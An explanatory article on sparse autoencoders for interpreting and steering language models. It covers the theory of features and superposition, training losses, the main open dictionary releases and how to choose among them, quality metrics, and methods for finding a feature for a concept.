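# Open sparse autoencoder dictionaries for language models, and steering on individual features

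## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic let the public chat with a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question. Engineers had made it do this by holding one quantity in the middle of its computation at a high value while it wrote. They had not retrained the model or mentioned the bridge in its instructions.

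That quantity was the value of a feature, one entry in a dictionary learned from the model's internal numbers by a separate, shallow network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rewrites the numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text as a sum of a few patterns from the dictionary, which holds thousands or millions. Researchers hope that many of these patterns match ideas a person can name.

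### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts compute something from the token's running list of numbers and add the result back to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), Google DeepMind's report on a large set of open sparse autoencoders, describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

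An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one place in the model, for instance the residual stream after layer 12. It depends only on the text up to and including that token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" has to be the same in both sentences, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later.

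### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each position in an MLP's activation vector is called a neuron. Some neurons correspond to a recognisable concept, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic.

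Part of the reason may be that training favours a lower loss, and a neuron that responds to two unrelated contexts can achieve a lower loss than one that responds to a single context. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on in only the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron comes on in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

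There is even less reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and applies it to the residual stream too. If you apply a random invertible linear transformation to the numbers and undo it in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, but each number now holds something different. Any meaning they carry must therefore lie in directions that combine several of the numbers.

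### Two hypotheses

SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so when the concept is present, the activation contains some amount of a vector in that direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

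According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap a little, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of many others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference stays low if few concepts are present at once, which seems plausible for text, since most tokens have nothing to do with bridges or Korean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare concepts are the natural candidates for this kind of packing, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less.

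Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained one to compress five artificial inputs of differing importance into two dimensions. When the inputs were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the linear hypothesis is contested too. Both superposition and the linear hypothesis are best treated as working assumptions.

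### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If both hypotheses are true, every activation is roughly a sum of a few vectors from a long, unknown list, and the task is to recover that list from many examples. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate method for it that takes relatively little compute. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before SAEs. They chose SAEs partly because an SAE can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself can't use, whereas an SAE's encoder does about as much computation as one of the model's MLP layers.

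The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature values, one for each feature:

f = σ(Ex + b)

E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of learned offsets called biases, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero and leaves no negative ones. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the values that remain:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is another bias, and each d is a feature direction, a vector with as many numbers as the activation. Each feature therefore has a row of E that detects it and a vector d that it contributes. Steering uses d because the weights that detect a signal well may not resemble the signal itself. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that these weights also cancel out whatever else is in the activation.

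Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make a loss small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. S measures how far f is from sparse, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. For a given design and number of features, greater sparsity generally means less accurate reconstruction.

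Suppose a toy dictionary has no biases and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps only the largest. For the activation x = (3.2, 4.1), the dot products are 3.2, 4.1 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.2, so feature 3 gets the value 5.2 and the others get zero. The reconstruction is 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The error is (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1, compared with about 5.2 for the activation.

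Features 1 and 2 could have rebuilt x exactly, as 3.2d₁ + 4.1d₂, but both would have to be active. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, the one-feature version has a loss of 0.01 + λ and the two-feature version a loss of 2λ, so the one-feature version has the lower loss when λ exceeds 0.01. The two numbers in x don't determine which version to prefer. That choice comes from the assumption that few concepts are present at a time.

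### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature values. The penalty switches features off, but it also lowers the values of those that stay on, an effect called shrinkage. In the toy dictionary, with only feature 3 active and λ = 1, the penalty moves the value that minimizes the loss from 5.2 to 4.7, and the length of the error grows from 0.1 to about 0.5.

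ReLU has a further weakness, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates with a different toy model. The vector x = (3, 0) contains only feature 1, but its dot product with d₃ is 1.8 because the two features' directions overlap, and ReLU lets this false reading through. A bias of −1.8 would reduce it to zero, but would also reduce the genuine reading of 5.2 to 3.4.

TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The toy encoder above is a TopK encoder with k = 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and that the gap widened with scale. A plain TopK encoder uses the same number of features for every token, whether it is a comma or a technical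 term. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the total across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. A threshold of 2 on feature 3 would remove the false 1.8 and keep the 5.2. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, regardless of their size. Because that number changes in jumps, ordinary gradient training can't use the loss to adjust the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope in a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Randomly chosen features from both kinds were about equally interpretable. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, as does its successor for the newer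 Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

### Width, L0 and reconstruction error

The width of a trained dictionary is its number of features, which ranges from about 16,000 to about a million in Gemma Scope. Its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. With ReLU and the original JumpReLU loss, the trainer can influence L0 only indirectly, through λ. TopK fixes L0 in advance, and McDougall and colleagues changed the JumpReLU penalty to aim for a chosen L0, with targets between 10 and 150.

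Reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂, and researchers report it in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Delta loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. Lieberum and colleagues found that unexplained variance was roughly similar across the places where they trained SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream, probably because everything downstream depends on it. Delta loss can be large even with a very wide dictionary. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

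### Features and concepts

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but has no term for whether those features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could assign a separate feature to every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, yet reveal no structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), accordingly distinguishes good reconstruction from recovery of the true directions. It cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. This check isn't possible with a real language model because its true directions are unknown.

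In practice, people look at the text on which a feature is active. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that its highest values fall almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its lower values on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. People attached the label "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, and it fits the feature's strong activity better than its weak activity. Some papers, including both Gemma Scope reports, call the learned entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the entries may or may not represent.

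### Origins

Sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and researchers had applied it to transformers by 2021. The present line of work took shape in autumn 2023 with two papers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained ReLU SAEs on the residual streams of the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, though the advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and studied a 4,096-feature dictionary in detail. They took no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are only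 a convenient description.

In 2024, researchers extended the method to large models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead features in their GPT-4 dictionary, partly because they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Both models are proprietary, which made it hard for anyone outside the two companies to build on the results, as Lieberum and colleagues note.

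## Which dictionaries have been released, and how to choose one

Since 2024, several groups have published dictionaries for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

### What a release contains

Every release includes a file of weights, which holds the encoder, the feature directions and the biases. Most also include a small configuration file. McDougall and colleagues save one with each SAE in Gemma Scope 2 so users can look up the SAE's exact L0.

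Some releases contain little besides the weights. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, with all its weights in one 4.3 GB file. Goodfire doesn't state the width (the number of features), but you can work it out from the file size. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so each feature needs 8,192 weights in the encoder and 8,192 in the decoder, at four bytes each. The file can therefore hold about 65,600 features, so the width is almost certainly 65,536.

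Labels are often missing or incomplete. Goodfire provided them only through its online service, Ember. In February 2026 the company added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), its report on an earlier dictionary, saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* announced self-published dictionaries for all 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Only 50 of the 43,008 features in each layer are labeled, each with one label from Claude and one from GPT-4o.

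The training text is usually missing as well. Google trained Gemma Scope on the kind of text it uses to pretrain its own models, and Alibaba's Qwen Team used in-house data. This matters because a dictionary learns features only for what appears in its training text. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile, a public text collection, its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suspect the training text was mostly English.

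Publishers can also remove features from a dictionary before releasing it. Goodfire removed toxic features from the 70B dictionary, and invites safety researchers to ask for them. So the model may still represent a concept that you can't find in its dictionary.

### The main releases

Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. It has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the versions of each at different levels of sparsity. Three months later, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*, with two widths at each of four sites in all 32 layers. At one of the four sites they trained transcoders, which approximate the MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation.

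Goodfire covered only one layer per model and trained on conversations with instruct models. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and instruct versions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) followed in April and covers seven models. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

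In the table, K stands for 1,024 and M for 1,024 × 1,024. "Residual" means the residual stream at the end of a layer.

| Release | Model | Base or instruct | Layers | Sites | Widths | L0 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | base | all 26 | residual, attention, MLP; transcoders | 16K, 64K; up to 1M at a few layers | several for each | CC BY 4.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | base | all 42 | residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 128K; up to 1M at a few layers | several for each | CC BY 4.0 |
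| | Gemma 2 9B | instruct | 9, 20, 31 | residual | 16K, 128K | several for each | CC BY 4.0 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34 | residual | 128K | several for each | CC BY 4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | base | all 32 | residual, attention, MLP; transcoders | 32K, 128K | 50 | see repository |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | instruct | 19 | residual | see repository | 91 | see repository |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | instruct | 50 | residual | 64K (from file size) | 121 | Llama 3.3 Community License |
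| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | both | all | residual, attention, MLP; transcoders | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | CC BY 4.0 |
| | the same | both | four per model | the same | 16K, 64K, 256K; 1M for residual | 10, 50, 150 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | base | all | residual | 32K for the two smaller models, 64K for the others | 50, 100 | see repository |
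| | Qwen3.5 27B | instruct | all 64 | residual | 80K | 50, 100 | see repository |
| | Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | base | all | residual | 32K, 128K | 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K | see repository |

Google counts layers from 0, but the Qwen Team's list starts at 1, so comparing layers between the two requires checking the numbering first. In the dictionaries for the Qwen mixture-of-experts models, width and L0 change together, so you can't tell which of them causes a difference between two dictionaries. The licences in the table apply only to the dictionaries, and Gemma 2 itself has a separate, custom licence.

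There are many smaller releases. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a dictionary for Llama 3 8B on Hugging Face by July 2024. It also published one for Llama 3.1 8B and a series of dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M, with widths from 768 to about 131,000. OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small alongside its SAE research on GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists dictionaries by individual researchers for Olmo 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It also lists a version of Llama Scope for a Llama model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output. In June 2026 David Chanin published *Gemma 4 SAEs*, which includes a dictionary of width 128K for the 31B model.

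### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens is a Python library that downloads a dictionary and loads it with one line of code. You give it the name of a release, such as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, and the name of one SAE in it, such as `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`. To try a dictionary from another group, you change the two names. For example, *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lists SAELens release names for dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B.

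The two example names above are from Google's instructions for the 4B instruct model and seem to contain a mistake. McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that folder, so layer 12 shouldn't be in it. Dictionaries for the other layers are in a separate folder, `resid_post_all`.

You can browse features on Neuronpedia without writing code. Each feature's page shows passages on which it was active and its label, if it has one. For Goodfire's 70B dictionary, the passages come from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each, so a very rare feature may have few examples. In 2026, the page for feature 44,875 of that dictionary had no label, but visitors could ask a small Claude model to write one.

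For some dictionaries, Neuronpedia also runs the language model, so you can type in a sentence and see which features it activates. In mid-2026 this live search was available for Goodfire's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* and for *Llama Scope*. It was switched off for *Qwen Scope* and Chanin's 31B dictionary, where visitors could only browse stored examples and search the labels. McDougall and colleagues also have an interactive Gemma Scope 2 demo on the site, devoted to safety-relevant features of the 27B instruct model.

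Steering is another separate function on the site. When Neuronpedia added gpt-oss-20b in late 2025, users could run text through the model immediately, but steering was due later. Anyone who plans to use the website should therefore check what it offers for the exact model and layer they need. Those with SAELens and a suitable graphics card can work without the website.

### What it costs to train a set of dictionaries

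Using released dictionaries can save a lot of training. Each Qwen3.5 27B dictionary has 81,920 features, and the model's activations have 5,120 numbers, so the feature directions take 81,920 × 5,120 weights, or about 419 million. The encoder needs the same number, for a total of about 839 million. Dictionaries for all 64 layers have about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model. The Qwen Team trained two such sets, one for each L0.

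Training also takes a lot of data. Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and every token produces an activation with thousands of numbers. Storing 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB of disk space. The whole project took about 20 PiB of storage and more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. For Gemma Scope 2, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

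Training a single dictionary takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that, after optimisation, one training step for a 128K dictionary took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each step uses 4,096 activations, so 8 billion tokens take about 1.95 million steps, or roughly a day. But Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites in each, so covering every site at one width and one level of sparsity would take about 126 days on the same chips, not counting the compute needed to produce the activations by running the model.

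You need only the published dictionary for the layer you are interested in. One of the Qwen3.5 27B dictionaries takes about 3.4 GB with 32-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. Lieberum and colleagues found that the lower precision made almost no difference to Gemma Scope's performance.

### Measures of quality

Both Gemma Scope reports note that researchers don't agree on how to judge a dictionary's quality. The metrics published with a release are still useful for comparing the dictionaries in it, but they are harder to compare between releases because groups define them differently.

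Llama Scope's figures for explained variance, roughly 0.65 to 0.75 for three residual-stream layers, can't be compared with Google's because the formulas differ. Google reports the share of variance left unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. Llama Scope reports the share explained, and its formula divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a dictionary always outputs their mean, (10, 0). The dictionary explains none of the variance by Google's measure but 1 − 1/101, or 99%, by Llama Scope's, because Llama Scope's formula gives credit for reproducing the large component that both activations share.

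Delta loss, which measures the damage to the model's predictions, has a more direct meaning. For their 128K dictionary at layer 15, He and colleagues measured a rise of 0.162. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so this rise multiplies that probability by e^−0.162 ≈ 0.85 on (geometric) average, a drop of 15%.

Goodfire uses a related measure called fidelity, which divides delta loss by the rise in loss when the SAE's output is set to zero. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than deleting the activation. This can make a dictionary look very good, because deleting an activation from the residual stream raises the loss so much. If deletion raised the loss by 8, for example, a delta loss of 0.162 would give a score of 0.02.

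McDougall and colleagues plot reconstruction quality against L0 for Gemma Scope 2, using 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens. Reconstruction improves with a higher L0 and with a wider dictionary. The sites differ in the same way as in the first Gemma Scope. Interpretability scores hardly change with width or L0. To get those scores, they had a language model describe a feature from examples, then had a model use the description to identify which other passages activate the feature.

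The number of features counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. He and colleagues counted a feature as inactive if it stayed at zero for 100,000 tokens, and aimed for about 10% of features to be inactive. In a dictionary with 1M features and an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on one token in 21,000, or about five times in 100,000. Many working features are rarer than average and would be counted as dead. The Qwen Team added a term to the loss to revive dead features, and reports only that almost all its dictionaries have a negligible number of them.

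Features that are active too often are also a problem. In 2024 Goodfire kept the older ReLU design because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some features that were active very often, and the first Gemma Scope contained a cluster of them. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a frequency penalty to the loss. They say an aggressive version can eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. In their tests, high-frequency features were slightly less interpretable than the rest.

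None of these numbers measures how well a dictionary works for a practical task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) to test this. It combines eight measures, including how well a few features can detect a known concept and whether switching features off can remove knowledge from the model. They found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. It therefore makes sense to use reconstruction scores to rule out bad dictionaries, then choose among the rest by trying them on the task at hand.

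### Choosing a model, a site and a layer

The choice of model limits your other choices. The model needs to be large enough to show the behaviour you want to study and small enough to run on your hardware. Gemma 3 270M will run on an ordinary laptop, and because Gemma Scope 2 includes the same kinds of dictionary for all five sizes, you can start there and move to a larger model later. The first Gemma Scope is older, but much more published SAE research has used its model. Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model in the table, but its release covers only one layer, at one width and one L0.

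Steering is usually done on the residual stream. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream dictionaries for finding features connected with a behaviour, and transcoders for tracing how features in different layers affect each other. One reason to prefer the residual stream is that it holds everything the earlier layers have passed on, whereas the output of an attention or MLP block is only what that block adds. Dictionaries for those blocks are more useful for finding which part of a layer wrote a piece of information.

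Google and the Llama Scope team disagree about which site gives the best reconstructions. The Llama Scope team found that their residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than those at the other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. They suggest that a single block often writes only a small part of a feature, which makes the feature hard to learn from that block's output. Google found that delta loss was worse in the residual stream. A difference in delta loss is a weak reason to pick one site over another, since a small delta loss at an MLP may just mean that the model can do without most of that MLP's output.

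Google DeepMind suggests starting with the four layers that have the most dictionaries, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Goodfire chose layer 19 of 32 and layer 50 of 80, both about 60% of the way through. A change in an early layer can affect the computation in many later layers, but the activation there has had little processing. In a very late layer, the next token is nearly determined. The last layer can be unusual in other ways too, as Llama Scope's results on instruct models show below. The middle is a sensible place to start, but the best layer varies between concepts, so trying several is worthwhile.

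### Choosing a width and an L0

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better at the same L0, and its features tend to be more specific. For example, the 128K dictionary from He et al. at layer 15 has a feature that is active only on Brexit, whereas the closest match in their 32K dictionary is a general feature for historical movements. The feature you need to steer a model towards a narrow topic may therefore exist only in the wider dictionary.

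A wider dictionary can be worse for steering on a broad concept, because one feature in a narrow dictionary may become several specialised ones in a wide dictionary. You then have to find them all or accept that you are steering on only part of the concept. Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries at the same place in the model, doubling the width each time from 16K to 512K, so that others could study this effect. Wider dictionaries also take up more memory and have more features to search. Google recommends 64K or 256K for most purposes, and suggests 16K for tracing connections between features, where the computation needed grows quickly with width.

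Choosing an L0 involves a similar tradeoff. A lower L0 leaves fewer active features to inspect for each token, but more of the activation goes into the reconstruction error, which no feature explains. McDougall and colleagues found that L0 had no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma Scope 2, although Goodfire mentions a common belief that a lower L0 makes features more interpretable. McDougall and colleagues recommend their "medium" setting, with an L0 between 30 and 60. A user can check how much a result depends on this choice by repeating the experiment with the other two settings, but only four layers have all three.

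The L0 listed in a table is an average over a particular kind of text, at least for dictionaries that use thresholds. Llama Scope's dictionaries do, because He and colleagues converted them from TopK to JumpReLU after training, so that a feature no longer goes to zero just because others on the same token are stronger. The training passages were 1,024 tokens long. On documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55 by the end, and the reconstruction error was 12% higher.

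### Matryoshka training

McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a Matryoshka loss, as did Chanin for Gemma 4. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls. The trainer puts the features in a fixed order and chooses several groups, each of which contains the one before it. These might be the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and finally all of them. Every group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the loss has one error term for each:

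loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + λS(f)

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group, x̂₂ from the next, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the toy dictionary from the previous section, the three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3.2, 4.1). The smallest group's squared error is 0.01 if it contains only feature 3, and 4.1², or about 16.8, if it contains only feature 1. Averaged over many activations, the loss favours putting the features that reduce the error most on their own at the start of the list.

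These tend to be features for general concepts, since a small group has to handle all kinds of text. In an ordinary wide dictionary, a general feature may stop responding to cases that have a more specific feature, which is called absorption. A Matryoshka loss discourages absorption because the small groups don't contain the specific features and would leave those cases unexplained. Google DeepMind gives reduced absorption as its reason for using the method. This fits the results in SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on the usual measures but much better on tests of how well a dictionary separates concepts.

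One practical consequence is that a feature's number is now informative. McDougall and colleagues found that low-numbered features in the residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B are active significantly more often than high-numbered ones, although the order isn't strict. A search for a broad concept can reasonably start with the low numbers.

### Base or instruct

Most people want to steer a model that answers questions, but many of the dictionaries in the table were trained on base models. Several tests suggest that these dictionaries carry over fairly well to instruct models. Lieberum and colleagues had the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base and instruct versions. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the instruct ones did, but compared less well on unexplained variance. Lieberum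 and colleagues speculate that instruction training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat features that have little effect on the next token.

He et al. ran the dictionaries they had trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the instruct version, using 4,000 real conversations. The dictionary that raised the base model's loss by 0.162 raised the instruct model's by only 0.090. They attribute the difference to conversations being less sensitive to small errors, rather than to the dictionary suiting the instruct model better. Only the dictionaries for the last layer did clearly worse on the instruct model.

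Both tests measure reconstruction, and Goodfire's experience with steering was less encouraging. It tried training on base models and on ordinary web text, and found that the features didn't transfer as well to chat. The company's explanation is that many of the features that shape a response, such as one for answering in a certain style, are active on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which web text lacks. Adding web text to the chat data produced a greater variety of features, many of them interpretable, but they seemed much less suitable for steering. Goodfire doesn't give figures for any of this, so this is an informed impression, but it is the only one of the three comparisons that looked at steering.

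Gemma Scope 2 has instruct dictionaries for every model. McDougall and colleagues made them by continuing to train the finished base dictionaries on conversations. They took the users' messages from two public collections and had Gemma 3 write the replies. This took less training than starting from scratch, and it makes it possible to compare a feature in the base dictionary directly with its counterpart in the instruct dictionary, for example to study what instruction training did to a concept.

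For steering a chat model, an instruct dictionary is the safer choice where one exists. But "instruct" in a table refers only to the model, so the dictionary may not have been trained on chat text. The Qwen Team trained all its dictionaries on pretraining data, including the one for the instruct version of Qwen3.5 27B, so that dictionary may lack the chat features that Goodfire found most useful.

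## Finding the feature for a concept

A released dictionary is a numbered list of directions, and a feature's number doesn't indicate what the feature responds to. To find a feature for a concept, you can search the labels, compare how strongly features activate on texts with and without the concept, or look for features that make words related to the concept more likely. Candidates found by any of these methods often fail to steer the model.

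### Searching the labels

If a dictionary has labels, you can type "classical music" into Neuronpedia and get the features whose labels match. Language models write nearly all of these labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for generating them (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024) and, with Neuronpedia, released the resulting labels for several dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

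The pipeline runs the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature is active, and lists the feature values after each passage. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reads the passages and writes a short label describing what the marked tokens have in common. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features cost about $200 at the prices of the time.

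A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. If it is given only the passages where the feature's value is highest, it writes a concise, specific label that often misses the feature's weaker activity, as the label "Golden Gate Bridge" does. Passages from the whole range of values produce a label that covers more of the activity, but Paulo and colleagues found that it can be too broad to mean much.

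To score a label, researchers check how well it predicts where the feature is active. In the older method, simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that need less compute. In detection, the model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that has the right word but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so both scores are useful.

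With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Detection scores seem to be about as reliable as simulation scores. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted the feature's activity in 700 passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

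The scores are useful for spotting vague labels. A feature labelled as feminine third-person pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection, while one labelled as nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts scored 0.68. Guessing scores 0.5 if half the test passages activate the feature.

A search can fail even when the dictionary has a feature for the concept. About 15% of the features in a 131K dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline had nothing to label them from, though only 1% stayed inactive on text closer to the SAE's training data. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to reveal a feature that depends on a whole page. Two features for the same thing can have quite different free-form labels, so it's worth searching for several wordings of a concept. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form labels with a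 structured pattern language, which was about as accurate and gave more consistent descriptions.

A feature's label is best treated as a hypothesis to test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated this for Gemma 2 with an agent that proposes competing labels for a feature and tests them on prompts written to distinguish between them. The resulting labels were better than those written in one pass.

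### Contrasting two sets of texts

You can also search a dictionary that has no labels. Collect some texts that have the property you want and some that lack it (text that people have already tagged, such as forum posts, can save work here). Run both sets through the model and the SAE, average each feature's value over each set, and subtract:

Δⱼ = (mean of fⱼ over texts with the property) − (mean of fⱼ over texts without it)

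The features with the largest Δ are the candidates. The subtraction matters because many features are active on almost any text. Suppose feature A has a mean value of 8 on Chinese text and 7.5 on English text, and feature B has means of 3 and 0.1. Feature A is stronger on Chinese text, but its Δ is only 0.5, while B's is 2.9. Feature A may well respond to something both languages share, such as punctuation.

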